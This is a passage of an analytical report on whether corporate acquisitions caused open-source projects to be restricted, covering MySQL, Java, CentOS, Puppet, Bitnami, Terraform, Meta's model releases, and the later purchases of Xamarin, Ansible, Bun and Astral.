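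MariaDB did well but did not displace MySQL. Wikipedia's parent organisation and Google switched to MariaDB. In *Open source should learn from Linux, not MySQL*, Assay also lists ServiceNow and says the moves involved thousands of servers. SkySQL, a company run partly by former MySQL people, invested nearly $20 million in MariaDB and merged with Widenius's firm. Birkinbine cites a 2014 estimate that MySQL had about 58% of the market and MariaDB about 18%.

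### Where MySQL stands in 2026

For several years Oracle put much of its effort into HeatWave, a paid cloud version of MySQL with features that the free edition lacks. In September 2025 it laid off around 70 developers from the core MySQL team, according to heise online's *No end for MySQL*. In *An Open Letter to Oracle*, Tkachenko (2026) says that Oracle cut roughly half the staff overall and now expects the remaining engineers to develop cloud services too. Tkachenko has a stake in the argument as a co-founder of Percona, which sells MySQL support, but Oracle's own slides confirm the general direction. In the presentation *MySQLコミュニティとの連携の新方針*, Oracle director Kajiyama (2026) reports that the separate MySQL development unit has become part of Oracle's cloud division.

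The public MySQL repository on GitHub went quiet after October 2025, and some people wrongly concluded that Oracle had abandoned the database. *Separating FUD and Reality* (Vural, 2026) explains that Oracle's engineers work in private repositories and that Oracle copies the code to GitHub in large batches when it makes a release. A gap on GitHub therefore means only that no release has come out, and the next batch arrived in January. Vural works for Percona and had earlier documented a long decline in MySQL's development, so the explanation is unlikely to reflect a bias toward Oracle.

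Oracle promised almost exactly this practice for Solaris in the 2010 memo, saying it would develop the software privately and publish the source after each release. It has kept the practice up with MySQL. Users get every version under the GPL, but outsiders can't see or influence most of the work until it is finished.

More than 500 people signed an open letter in early 2026 asking Oracle to discuss a neutral foundation for MySQL. LinuxInsider's *Oracle Declines Community Proposal for Neutral MySQL Foundation* reports that Oracle met the organisers on March 5 and turned them down. The Stack reports that some campaigners then launched the OurSQL Foundation without Oracle.

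Oracle made some concessions. It announced that MySQL 9.7, which came out in April, would bring vector functions and other features to the free edition. In August it formed a steering committee. Oracle's *MySQL Community Governance Model* called for Oracle's representatives to hold the majority, but its *MySQL Community Steering Committee* lists only three people from Oracle, including the chair, among the seven members. The other four come from Amazon, Booking.com, Google and JPMorgan Chase. However, Oracle chose the first members and keeps control of licensing, trademarks and legal matters. Contributors still have to sign Oracle's agreement.

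Some signs point to real cooperation. Engineers from Oracle, Google and Amazon now work together every week on vector indexes, which speed up the similarity searches common in AI applications, according to Oracle's newsletter. Preuss (2026), in *Village News*, lists a sixth public community meeting in October. MariaDB shipped maintenance releases for four supported versions on November 16, according to the same roundup. Frédéric Descamps, Oracle's former MySQL community manager, wrote the announcement for the MariaDB Foundation.

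### Java: open source, guarded trademark

Sun had begun releasing Java's core under the GPL in 2006, with an exception that let people run closed programs on it, and Oracle kept that arrangement. Java was valuable to Oracle, which sold business software built on it. Tux Machines' *Oracle's on and off relations with open source software*, a repost of a 2024 article from The Register, describes Java as still contributing significantly to Oracle's profits while the rest of Sun's open-source portfolio declined.

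Oracle looked for ways to charge for Java. In 2010 it sued Google, which had written its own version of Java's interfaces for Android without using Sun's open licence. The case lasted until 2021, when the US Supreme Court ruled for Google. In 2019 Oracle began to charge businesses for updates to its own ready-to-run copies of Java, though it later made recent versions free for a limited period. The source code stayed open, so Amazon and others compiled it and offered their own copies for free. Companies that wanted free Java had to download it from another supplier, and some didn't realise this in time to avoid Oracle's fees.

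Java EE was a separate layer of specifications and code for large business applications. In 2017 Oracle announced that it would hand Java EE to the Eclipse Foundation. Eclipse received the code and the compatibility tests, but Oracle kept the Java trademark, so the project had to be renamed Jakarta EE.

Oracle gave the software away but kept the trademark, which caused a problem that did not arise with LibreOffice or Jenkins. Programs written for Java EE refer to its components by names that begin with "javax", and Oracle and Eclipse could not agree on terms that would let Eclipse develop those components further under the old names. From Jakarta EE 9, released in 2020, the names begin with "jakarta" instead. Anyone moving to the new version had to change the names throughout their own programs or run a tool that did it for them.

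### Why the outcomes differed

Competition with Oracle's own products is a poor predictor of which Sun projects Oracle dropped. MySQL was the obvious competitor, and Oracle has kept publishing it for almost 17 years. Yet within 18 months of buying Sun, Oracle gave up OpenOffice, which competed with nothing important that it sold.

Oracle's treatment of each project is better explained by how it expected to make money from the project and whether openness helped. Oracle wanted to sell Solaris as a premium system for its servers, but the open code let firms such as Nexenta sell products based on it. MySQL made money from support and commercial licences, which both depended on having many free users. Had Oracle closed it, many of those users would presumably have moved to MariaDB or to PostgreSQL, an independent open-source database, and few would have bought Oracle's main database. Java supported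 the rest of Oracle's software business. OpenOffice and Hudson earned little, so Oracle had little reason to keep them or to fight for them once the developers had left.

The pledges to the European regulators may have restrained Oracle for a while, but they can't be the main reason MySQL is still under the GPL, because they expired in December 2014.

Oracle's options depended on the copyrights it owned, and it had enough rights in OpenSolaris, MySQL and OpenOffice to change the terms of all three. It closed OpenSolaris, sold extras for MySQL and gave OpenOffice away under a looser licence. Someone who had read only the contributor agreements in January 2010 could have listed these options but not predicted which one Oracle would choose for each project.

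Trademarks forced a new name on every group that left. How much this hurt depended on how closely the users were paying attention.

The last difference was whether enough people who understood the code could leave together. Hudson had a founder and a few hundred contributors who already ran the project day to day. With Solaris, many people had to resign from Oracle, and other companies had to be willing to hire them. Without those employers, illumos would probably have had few people able to maintain it.

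### Strikers or beneficiaries?

Birkinbine compares forking to a strike. When an owner breaks a community's shared expectations, developers withdraw their labour, but unlike factory workers, they can take a copy of the product with them. On this reading, the Sun projects show developers successfully resisting a corporation.

The comparison between developers leaving and a strike fits OpenOffice best, since Oracle abandoned the product soon after its developers left. It also fits Hudson well. But a strike puts pressure on an employer who wants the work done, and by August 2010 Oracle no longer wanted outside help with Solaris. The Solaris engineers' departure hurt Oracle but didn't persuade it to reopen anything. With MySQL, Oracle replaced the people who left and kept its lead over MariaDB. None of these departures made Oracle restore open development of a project it had closed, although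 they did give users valuable alternatives.

Companies and investors also paid for work attributed to the "community." Nexenta and the cloud company Joyent employed leading illumos developers, and investors financed MariaDB. Many of the people involved changed employers and kept working on the same code. A project with equally devoted volunteers but no such backers might well have failed.

ITPro Today's *How Oracle's Acquisition Was Actually the Best Thing to Happen to MySQL* (2018) argues the opposite, relying mainly on Dave Stokes, then Oracle's MySQL community manager. Stokes said that Oracle identified MySQL's weak points, hired engineers to fix them and otherwise interfered very little. Some users who had planned to move to MariaDB came back because MySQL had a data type for JSON, a common format for exchanging data, and MariaDB did not. Stokes had a reason to praise his employer, but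 the features were real, and the article cites similar praise from an evangelist at Percona. Sun was in financial trouble before the sale, so it probably wouldn't have spent more on MySQL than Oracle did.

In the seven years after that article, Oracle's attention moved to HeatWave, commits to the public code declined (InfoQ, *MySQL Repository Analysis Reveals Declining Development and Shrinking Contributor Base*, 2025), and the layoffs followed. Michael Stonebraker, who created the forerunner of PostgreSQL, now credits Oracle's handling of MySQL for PostgreSQL's success, according to ServerNews' *«Спасибо, Oracle!»* (2026). Stonebraker is hardly neutral, but Tkachenko also says that PostgreSQL has become the default choice for new projects.

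Both readings of MySQL seem right, but about different years. Oracle's money improved MySQL for most of a decade, and then Oracle chose to spend it elsewhere. Birkinbine, writing before the pledges expired, feared that MySQL might end up like OpenSolaris, while ITPro Today considered the matter settled in Oracle's favour. Neither expected MySQL to stay fully licensed as open source while Oracle cut the staff who write it. A buyer's conduct in the first few years after an acquisition is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the fifteenth.

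The table gives the position for each project.

| Project and licence at the sale | Did published versions stay usable? | Did new open versions appear? | Did the download place stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSolaris (CDDL) | Yes, apart from the pieces that Sun had never opened | Oracle stopped in August 2010. The illumos developers continued. | No. Oracle stopped updating the public source and later shut the project's website. |
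| OpenOffice (LGPL) | Yes | Yes, slowly from Apache and much faster from LibreOffice | Yes, under Apache's control since 2011 |
| Hudson (MIT) | Yes | Oracle and then Eclipse continued it for a few years. Jenkins replaced it. | For a time, but the active developers had moved to a new site |
| MySQL (GPL, or a paid licence) | Yes | Yes, from Oracle, which has also sold closed extras since 2011, and from MariaDB | Yes. Oracle posts the source after each release. |
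| Java core (GPL with an exception) | Yes | Yes, from Oracle | Yes for the source. Oracle charges businesses for some of its ready-to-run copies, but others offer free ones. |
| Java EE (CDDL or GPL) | Yes | Yes, from Eclipse, as Jakarta EE | It moved to Eclipse, under the new name. |

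## How have other owners restricted access after a purchase, and was the purchase the cause?

Oracle stopped publishing the source code of Solaris, but most owners use one of two milder methods. They keep publishing source code but reserve the ready-to-run program for paying customers, or they release later versions under a stricter license. Both methods leave the versions already published free to use.

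Withholding the ready-to-run program can hurt users even when all the code stays open. Somebody has to compile the code into a program, test and package it, and repeat this for each security fix. Many firms got this work from the owner for free and have no staff who could take it over.

### Red Hat under IBM

Red Hat sells support for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a Linux operating system for businesses. IBM agreed to buy the company in October 2018 and completed the purchase in July 2019. People who didn't want to pay for RHEL could use CentOS Linux, which volunteers had started by compiling RHEL's published source code and removing Red Hat's name. Red Hat had hired the project's main developers and taken over the CentOS name in 2014.

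In December 2020 Red Hat announced that CentOS Linux 8 would end a year later, although users had expected updates until 2029. CentOS Linux had been a free copy of the finished RHEL product. Its replacement, CentOS Stream, runs slightly ahead of RHEL and previews the next release. In its answers to users' questions, CentOS said that nobody would stop them from building their own packages from the code. But a continuation of CentOS Linux would get no hardware or staff from the project and could not use the name. Red Hat softened the change in early 2021 by letting individuals run RHEL for free on up to 16 machines.

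A CentOS co-founder soon started a replacement called Rocky Linux, and the software company CloudLinux started another, AlmaLinux. Both projects compiled the RHEL source code that Red Hat still posted on a public site. CentOS had promised in the same answers, "Nothing will change about how the source code is published."

On June 21, 2023, Red Hat made CentOS Stream the only public source of RHEL code and kept the exact code of RHEL for customers and partners. McGrath, the vice president in charge of RHEL, said that maintaining a redundant set of files had become inefficient. Larabel (2023) pointed out in *Red Hat Now Limiting RHEL Sources To CentOS Stream* that the move made it harder for AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux and Oracle Linux to match RHEL exactly. In a second post a few days later, McGrath objected to people who rebuild RHEL for profit without adding anything to it. This seems closer to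 the real reason, since Red Hat had to prepare the files for its customers anyway and posting them can't have cost much.

Much of RHEL is under the GPL, which entitles anyone who receives the program to its source and lets them pass that source on. Red Hat gives customers the source, but its terms let it end a customer's subscription for republishing that source. Geerling (2024), in *Corporate Open Source is Dead*, says that Red Hat "found a way to just barely comply" with the GPL.

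The free alternatives to RHEL survived. AlmaLinux stopped copying RHEL exactly and now aims only to run the same programs, while Rocky Linux gets the source code from places where Red Hat still publishes it, such as container images. Oracle, SUSE and CIQ, the company behind Rocky Linux, formed an alliance called OpenELA to share source code.

Red Hat also continued to develop its software in the open. *A guide for using CentOS Project code* (Exelbierd, 2021), a page that Red Hat updated after the 2023 change, directs readers to a public site with the CentOS Stream source code. However, CentOS Stream gets security fixes after RHEL does, with no guaranteed timing, so anyone who builds on it may have to wait for them.

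It is hard to tell how much IBM influenced either change. Red Hat already disliked competitors reusing its work. In 2011 it began publishing the RHEL kernel, the core of the system, with all its own changes merged in, which made individual fixes harder to identify and reuse. It gained the power to end CentOS Linux when it took over the project in 2014, before IBM's purchase. IBM may have pressed for more revenue after paying about $34 billion, but no public document shows that it ordered either change.

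### Puppet under Perforce

Puppet is a program that keeps large numbers of servers configured as their administrator specified. Perforce, which sells tools for programmers, bought the company behind it in May 2022, according to *Perforce forks Puppet, community considers Muppet*. For more than two years afterwards, anyone could still download ready-made Puppet packages for free.

Puppet (2024) announced in November that its new packages would move to a private location in early 2025. Developers could use them for free on up to 25 machines if they accepted a licence agreement, and anyone with more machines would have to pay. The source code would stay public under the Apache licence, but Perforce would update it less often.

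The announcement gave security as the main reason. Puppet's staff had dealt with a possible misconfiguration in some of their GitHub repositories that summer. They also wanted to spend less time on public code and more on new products. The security problem could justify building the packages somewhere more secure, but it doesn't explain why users with more than 25 machines should have to pay.

The firm Overlook InfraTech soon offered free packages built from the public code. Vox Pupuli is a volunteer group that maintains many of Puppet's add-on modules. Its *OpenVox Automation Framework* says it then became clear that Perforce was moving all further development into private copies, so the replacement packages grew into a fork. The group announced the fork in January 2025 under the name OpenVox, because Perforce owns the name Puppet. It calls OpenVox a soft fork, meaning that the group intends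 to keep it compatible with Perforce's version for as long as it can.

To stay compatible, the volunteers need to test their work against Perforce's version, but they and Perforce couldn't agree on terms. Vox Pupuli (2025) refused to sign the licence agreement because its restrictions would prevent effective testing and distribution of modules and might expose the group to legal claims. According to *An unsupportable path*, Perforce also insisted on keeping Facter private. This component gathers information about each machine, so a change to it that outsiders can't see could break their modules without warning.

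Ordinary users had an easier time. The FreeBSD operating system replaced its Puppet packages with OpenVox ones in 2025. FreeBSD's *OpenVox (Puppet)* describes switching as installing the new package and agreeing to remove the old one. It also says that Perforce "discontinued" open-source Puppet, although Perforce had promised continued access to the source. The Apache-licensed code stayed online, but it was no longer the version Perforce was working on.

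Perforce made these decisions, so the purchase is a plausible cause. But Puppet had struggled financially for years before the sale, as tension with its users grew. An independent Puppet that was running out of money might well have started charging for its packages too.

### Bitnami under VMware, then Broadcom

Bitnami has changed owners twice, so it allows a comparison between two owners of the same product. It packages other people's open-source programs, such as WordPress, to make them easy to install. Its main products are container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and Helm charts, which are instructions for installing programs on a cluster of machines.

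VMware bought Bitnami in 2019. *Changes to the Bitnami Image Catalog* (Engelhardt and Neubert, 2025) reports that VMware kept the free catalogue up to date. Broadcom acquired Bitnami when it bought VMware in November 2023.

Broadcom restricted the free Bitnami catalogue in the summer of 2025. Toma announced in *Broadcom Introduces Bitnami Secure Images For Production-Ready Containerized Applications* that from August 28 the free tier would include fewer images, available only in their latest version and intended for development. Companies would need a subscription for older versions or long-term support. The existing images would move to an archive and get no more security fixes.

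After complaints, Broadcom postponed the deletion of the old catalogue to September 29. In the meantime it took ten images at a time offline for a day or two, so that people who relied on them would notice. In *How to prepare for the Bitnami Changes coming soon*, Rueda Borrego (2025) advised users of the archive to make their own copies because Broadcom did not plan to keep it for long.

Toma presents the change as an improvement in security. Rueda Borrego also cites cost, saying that building and hosting images for the general public is "very expensive". The collection came to 84 terabytes. Rueda Borrego rejects competitors' claim that Bitnami was withdrawing its work from the public, because the source for the images and charts remains on GitHub under the Apache licence. The source is still public, but people mostly used Bitnami to avoid building anything themselves.

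In June 2026 Broadcom also removed its free images from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. AWS's *Bitnami image removal from ECR Public* counts 317 sets of images there and explains that a program already running would carry on, because the machine had its own copy. But if the program crashed, or the customer added a machine, the system would try to download the image again and fail. A company could therefore miss the problem for weeks and then discover it during another fault. Customers who had copied the images to their own storage could keep using them, but would have to find security updates elsewhere.

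Helm, the tool that installs the charts, was unaffected. It belongs to the nonprofit Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), and CNCF (2025) reassured users that no single company could change how the foundation runs it.

The licence and the product were the same under both owners. VMware kept the Bitnami catalogue free for more than four years, and Broadcom restricted it in less than two. Broadcom had stopped selling permanent licences for VMware's main products within weeks of buying the company, so the Bitnami decision fits its approach. Hosting costs may have risen, and VMware might eventually have restricted the catalogue too. Even so, this is the best evidence among these cases that a change of owner caused a restriction. VMware's record is equally good evidence that a purchase needn't lead to one.

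### HashiCorp relicensed first and sold later

HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from written descriptions, and Vault, which stores passwords and keys. It published both under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), a weak copyleft licence. On August 10, 2023, HashiCorp (2023) announced that future releases of these and several other products would use the Business Source License.

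HashiCorp's *Business Source License* is a source-available licence that lets people use the software in their businesses, but not offer it to others in a hosted or embedded form that competes with HashiCorp's paid versions. Each release moves to the MPL four years after publication, according to BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*, so the first restricted releases will become open source in 2027, when they will be badly out of date.

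HashiCorp explained the decision by complaining of vendors that used open-source work for their own commercial goals without contributing materially in return. Ordinary users would notice little, but competitors would lose access to new features and to future bug fixes and security patches.

Companies that had built businesses on Terraform asked HashiCorp to reverse the change and prepared a fork in case it refused. Edge (2023) reported on the effort within two weeks in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*. The fork joined the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large projects, took the name OpenTofu and published its first stable version in January 2024. It could use all of Terraform's MPL code but nothing HashiCorp wrote after the change. In April 2024 HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu of copying a newer feature. OpenTofu's developers denied it and traced the disputed code to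 an older MPL version.

Later that month IBM (2024) announced it would buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion. IBM was also backing OpenBao, a fork of HashiCorp's Vault that IBM engineers had helped create. Geerling hoped IBM might reunite OpenTofu with Terraform.

When IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in February 2025, it inherited the main restriction, the Business Source License, and left it in place. In December 2025 HashiCorp ended development of a tool that let programmers describe their Terraform setups in ordinary programming languages. The tool was still under the MPL, so its users were free to fork it.

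### Did HashiCorp change the licence to raise its price?

Geerling reports a suspicion that HashiCorp relicensed to look more profitable to a buyer. This is reasonable, because a licence that keeps competitors from selling Terraform should make it worth more to its owner, and a buyer gets that advantage without being blamed for the change. HashiCorp also needed good news, because its share price had dropped sharply in June 2023 after it published its quarterly results, according to ITPro's *HashiCorp prioritizes its business with BSL license switch*.

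HashiCorp's own account of the sale gives the suspicion little support. US law requires a listed company to tell its shareholders how a merger came about, and HashiCorp did so in a June 2024 filing. According to the filing, the board met on October 29, 2023, eleven weeks after the licence change, and discussed slow sales, larger competitors and the company's public promise to become profitable soon. The board considered a sale as one option and decided to sound out possible buyers. A committee for mergers and acquisitions had existed since May, but its original purpose, according to the filing, was to oversee purchases by HashiCorp.

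HashiCorp talked to 13 companies in its search for a buyer, and most soon lost interest. Those that gave a reason mentioned HashiCorp's size, its growth or other priorities. IBM offered $29 a share in February 2024. HashiCorp turned that down, asked for $37 and later $36, and accepted $35.

The company wrote this account for its shareholders and had lawyers check it, so it would be unlikely to admit to an embarrassing motive. According to the filing, the board had also considered a sale "from time to time" in earlier years. The executives who changed the licence could have had a buyer in mind without recording it in the minutes.

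The share price is stronger evidence that the new licence did not make HashiCorp more valuable, because investors should have noticed if it had. The shares closed at $19.65 on the day after the October meeting, and even the $35 a share that IBM paid was less than half the $80 at which HashiCorp went public in 2021.

RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) looked for a wider pattern in four listed companies that had relicensed: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Revenue kept growing after the change, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose sharply, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. Four companies are far too few to settle the matter, and RedMonk discloses that three of them were its clients. The study also cannot show how the companies would have done under their old licences.

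HashiCorp may have changed its licence in the hope of a better sale price, but the evidence suggests that any such plan failed. A simpler explanation is that HashiCorp was short of profit, so it first restricted its competitors and then, when that did not help quickly enough, looked for a buyer. For comparison, Confluent relicensed parts of its software in December 2018, seven years before IBM agreed to buy it in December 2025, so it is unlikely to have made the change to attract IBM.

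### Companies that relicensed without a sale

The database company MongoDB moved from an open-source licence to the Server Side Public License (SSPL) in October 2018, a year after it went public. Under the SSPL, anyone who offers the program as an online service must publish the software they use to run that service. Few cloud companies would accept this condition, and the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise the licence as open source. Elastic adopted the SSPL in 2021, alongside a licence of its own.

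Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, tightened its licensing in stages. Goodwin's *Moving away from open source* (2024) describes how the company restricted its add-on modules in 2018 and changed their terms again in 2022, while leaving the core under the permissive BSD licence. Redis had repeatedly said in public that the core would stay open, but it relicensed the core on March 20, 2024. Messick of Redis told ITPro that this was the only way to compete with Amazon and Google, which made money from the software without giving much back (*Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete"*).

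None of these three companies had been acquired. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* counts about 18 projects that their vendors had moved to non-open licences since 2018, and attributes the trend mainly to investors who wanted higher returns. It quotes the researcher Dirk Riehle, who explains that a young company gives its software away because it needs goodwill and users. Once the product has found its market, he says, goodwill matters less and the investors want their money back.

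Investors are likely to look for a buyer when they want their money back. If Riehle is right, restrictions and sales would therefore tend to occur close together even if neither led to the other, and it would be easy to mistake a purchase for the cause of a restriction.

Elastic and Redis later partly reversed their decisions, again without a new owner, while MongoDB has kept the SSPL. Elastic added the AGPL, an open-source licence, as an option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. The AGPL requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the source code. Redis's chief executive admitted that the restrictive licence had damaged the company's relationship with its community.

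### Meta closed its models and then opened some again

Messick compared the new Redis terms with the limit on very large companies in Meta's Llama licence. Meta's release policy has changed direction twice since Llama 4, even though Mark Zuckerberg has controlled the company throughout.

From 2023 to April 2025, Meta published the weights of its main language models under its own Llama licences. It then reorganised its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under a chief hired from outside. Shortly afterwards, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta released the unit's first flagship model, Muse Spark, in 2026 without publishing its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, from July 2026, announced an improved version, which developers could use through an interface on Meta's servers.

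A month later, Meta started releasing weights again with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good home computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the weights came under the Apache licence, which is less restrictive than any licence Meta had offered with Llama. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched the larger Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights.

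On October 15, Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agrees that it is the strongest American open model by some margin, and estimates that it and another new release roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

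A reversal in release policy shortly after a purchase is weak evidence by itself that the purchase caused it, because an AI lab can reverse its policy within months as its competitors, its managers and its confidence in its own models change. Meta released Muse Spark without weights and then released the weights of a later model, both without a change of owner. If a larger company had bought Meta's AI division in the spring of 2025, almost everyone would have blamed the buyer for the first change, and people might have credited it with the second.

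### How much can a sale explain?

If a company restricted access before anyone planned its sale, the sale can't have caused the restriction. The sale is also a doubtful cause if the company had already been moving toward restricting access for years.

| Project and buyer | Sale completed | Main restriction | Time after the sale | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHEL and CentOS, IBM | July 2019 | December 2020 and June 2023 | 17 months and almost four years | Red Hat's old dislike of companies that rebuilt RHEL |
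| Puppet, Perforce | May 2022 | November 2024 | Two and a half years | Puppet's money troubles before the sale |
| Bitnami, VMware | 2019 | None | – | – |
| Bitnami, Broadcom | November 2023 | August 2025 | 21 months | Rising hosting costs |
| Terraform and Vault, IBM | February 2025 | August 2023 | 18 months *before* | Pressure from investors, and competitors who used the code |

On this evidence, the purchase probably caused the restriction of Bitnami and may have caused that of Puppet. It probably played a small part at most in what happened to CentOS, and HashiCorp restricted Terraform on its own. Given these cases and those of MongoDB, Elastic, Redis and Meta, a good share of the restrictions that follow takeovers would probably have happened anyway. We can't estimate that share from these cases because they are all well known, and reporters cover owners that restrict access but rarely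 cover purchases after which nothing changes.

To estimate the share of restrictions that purchases caused, a researcher would have to start from a list of purchases rather than a list of scandals. They would match each purchased company with one that had not been bought but was similar before the purchase in age, profits, licence, control over the copyrights and competition from cloud companies. They would then count how many companies in each group restricted access over, say, the next five years. If 20 of 100 purchased companies did so, and 14 of the 100 companies matched with them, the purchases would account for about six of the 20 restrictions, and the other 14 would probably have happened under the old owners.

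The count would have to include withheld packages and deleted download pages as well as new licences. Otherwise Red Hat, Puppet and Bitnami would all appear to have restricted nothing. It should also start some time before each deal became public, to include owners who tightened their terms in the hope of a sale.

Even careful matching could miss differences between companies, since those that put themselves up for sale may be in worse trouble than their accounts show. Deals that fell through because a buyer withdrew or a regulator blocked the purchase would help, since those companies were also for sale but kept their old owners. If they restricted access about as often as the companies that were sold, the change of owner would be unlikely to be the cause.

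## Why have some buyers kept releasing, or opened more?

A buyer may publish as much as the previous owner did, or more, if free copies help it sell something else. Two products are complements when people want more of one as the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky observed that smart software companies try to make their products' complements cheap. A free AI model complements the chips that run it.

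### When giving a product away pays

An owner gains from a free release if

G > L + S

G is the extra profit the owner makes on whatever it sells alongside the product. L is the profit it loses because people no longer buy a closed version, and S is the cost of releasing and supporting the open one.

Only additional sales count towards G. If a hospital would have bought the same chips to run somebody else's free model, the release earned the chip maker nothing. The inequality leaves out the cost of building the product because an owner that has already built it can't recover that money under either option. A company that builds a model only to give it away has to add that cost to the right-hand side.

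Suppose a chip maker has trained a language model. (The numbers here are invented.) If it releases the weights, customers will spend an extra $1 billion a year on AI chips. The chip maker gets 60% of that spending and keeps half of its share as profit, so G is $300 million. It could have earned $50 million a year by selling access to the model, and the open version costs $30 million a year to support. G exceeds the sum of those two amounts by $220 million, so the release leaves the chip maker that much better off each year.

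Now suppose the model belongs to a company whose main business is selling access to it, at a profit of $400 million a year. After a release, some customers would run the model themselves, some would move to cheaper hosts and the rest would bargain for lower prices. Together they would cost the company $250 million. It would earn $40 million from support contracts but still pay $30 million to support the open version, so the release would leave it $240 million worse off.

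If the chip maker buys this second company, it acquires the access business along with the weights. G becomes $340 million, only slightly more than the $280 million for L and S together, so the chip maker would release a model that the old owner kept closed. But if the chip maker got only 40% of the extra chip spending, G would be $240 million and the model would stay closed.

A company that sells access to its models can also gain by releasing one that few people would pay for, if free users later buy access to a better one. This may be partly why OpenAI and Google publish some smaller models while keeping their best ones closed.

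### Microsoft opened Xamarin within weeks

Xamarin sold tools for writing iPhone and Android apps in Microsoft's programming language C#. Its business edition cost about $1,000 a year per developer for each type of phone. Microsoft bought the company in March 2016 and announced 13 days later that it would open-source the underlying technology, according to ADTmag's *Microsoft Open Sources Xamarin Runtime, Bundles It Free in Visual Studio* (2016).

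Microsoft also added the tools to Visual Studio, its programming environment, at no extra charge, even in the free edition for individuals and small teams (Microsoft, 2016). Mono, the core of Xamarin's technology, went to the .NET Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after Microsoft's open C# software. The foundation re-released Mono under the MIT licence, which opened some improvements for phones that Xamarin had kept proprietary. Microsoft added a promise about its patents. The rest of the development kit followed in April under the same licence.

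Xamarin's licence fees were small next to what Microsoft earned from Visual Studio subscriptions and its cloud, so L was small and G was potentially large. Microsoft's *The future of mobile app development* (2016) reports that in the two weeks after the announcement, nearly 3.5 times more developers started using Xamarin than ever before. The increase came mostly from making the tools free, since Microsoft had not yet opened the development kit. Once the tools were free, Microsoft had few licence sales left to lose by publishing the code as well.

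Microsoft ended support for Xamarin in May 2024 and moved its users to a successor, .NET MAUI, which is also under the MIT licence.

### Red Hat opened the product it was selling

Ansible, like Puppet, configures large numbers of computers automatically. The basic tool was already open source when Red Hat bought the company behind it in October 2015. The company made its money from Ansible Tower, a closed web console for scheduling jobs and controlling who could run them. Red Hat released the console's code under the Apache licence as AWX in September 2017, before IBM owned Red Hat.

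AWX is a harder test than Xamarin because it could replace Tower, the product Red Hat sold. Red Hat limited the lost sales by offering two versions. AWX got new features first but came without support, while Tower customers paid for a tested version with long-term maintenance. The complement was Red Hat's support, which it also sells with Linux. Outsiders can't easily tell whether AWX brought in enough new subscribers to make up for the lost sales. Red Hat may not have calculated this case by case, since it had a habit of opening closed software that it bought.

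Red Hat paused AWX releases in July 2024 to restructure the code and had not resumed them a year later. Its programmers kept working on the public code, and paying customers kept getting finished versions of Tower's successor. So opening a product after an acquisition did not guarantee regular releases for free users.

### Anthropic and Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun promised that the software would stay under the MIT licence and that the same team would keep developing it in public on GitHub. Anthropic repeated the licence promise in its own announcement.

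Anthropic ships its programming tool, Claude Code, as a Bun program. According to the Bun announcement, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." This gives Anthropic a good reason to maintain Bun but not to publish it, since a private Bun would run Claude Code just as well. Bun had no revenue, so Anthropic had no sales to lose by keeping it open. Outside users also report faults that might otherwise turn up in Claude Code. Some of those users are Anthropic's competitors, including the makers of the programming tool OpenCode, who benefit too.

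Anthropic has kept the licence promise. Bun's *License* page still listed the MIT licence in June 2026. The release record is more mixed, mainly because of a decision to rewrite Bun.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used an unreleased Claude model to translate more than half a million lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He says he switched because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) suspects that the interests of Anthropic, Bun's new owner, also played a part, because the rewrite was good advertising for Claude.

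Bun published a stable version on May 12 and did not publish another until August 20. According to Lockwood, Bun had not gone a full calendar month without a release since 2022. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on June 17, nine weeks before other users got a stable release. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found Bun 1.4.0 inside it while the latest stable release was still 1.3.14. During the wait, the code was public and anyone could install a test build.

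Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists the release dates that Bun announced and missed, starting with July 7. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). In one month, an automated account called robobun made about 15,800 changes, while Sumner made 790. Bun is still "built in public", as promised, but an outsider would struggle to follow development at that rate.

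Regular releases resumed after August. On October 10, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) announced fixes for 166 issues. Allam's *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (2026) reports that by the end of that month, the cloud service Trigger.dev was running version 1.4.4, which included fixes for security problems Bun had disclosed.

### OpenAI and Astral

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Astral, which makes three popular tools for the programming language Python. uv installs packages, Ruff checks and formats code, and ty finds mistakes in how a program uses data types. OpenAI wanted Astral's team to join the team that works on Codex, its programming agent (OpenAI, 2026).

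OpenAI promised less than Anthropic had. It said it would continue to support the tools after the deal closed, but did not name a licence in its announcement. Astral promised to "keep building in the open". The tools were under the Apache and MIT licences, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *OpenAI acquires Astral*, so users could fork them if OpenAI changed the terms of later versions.

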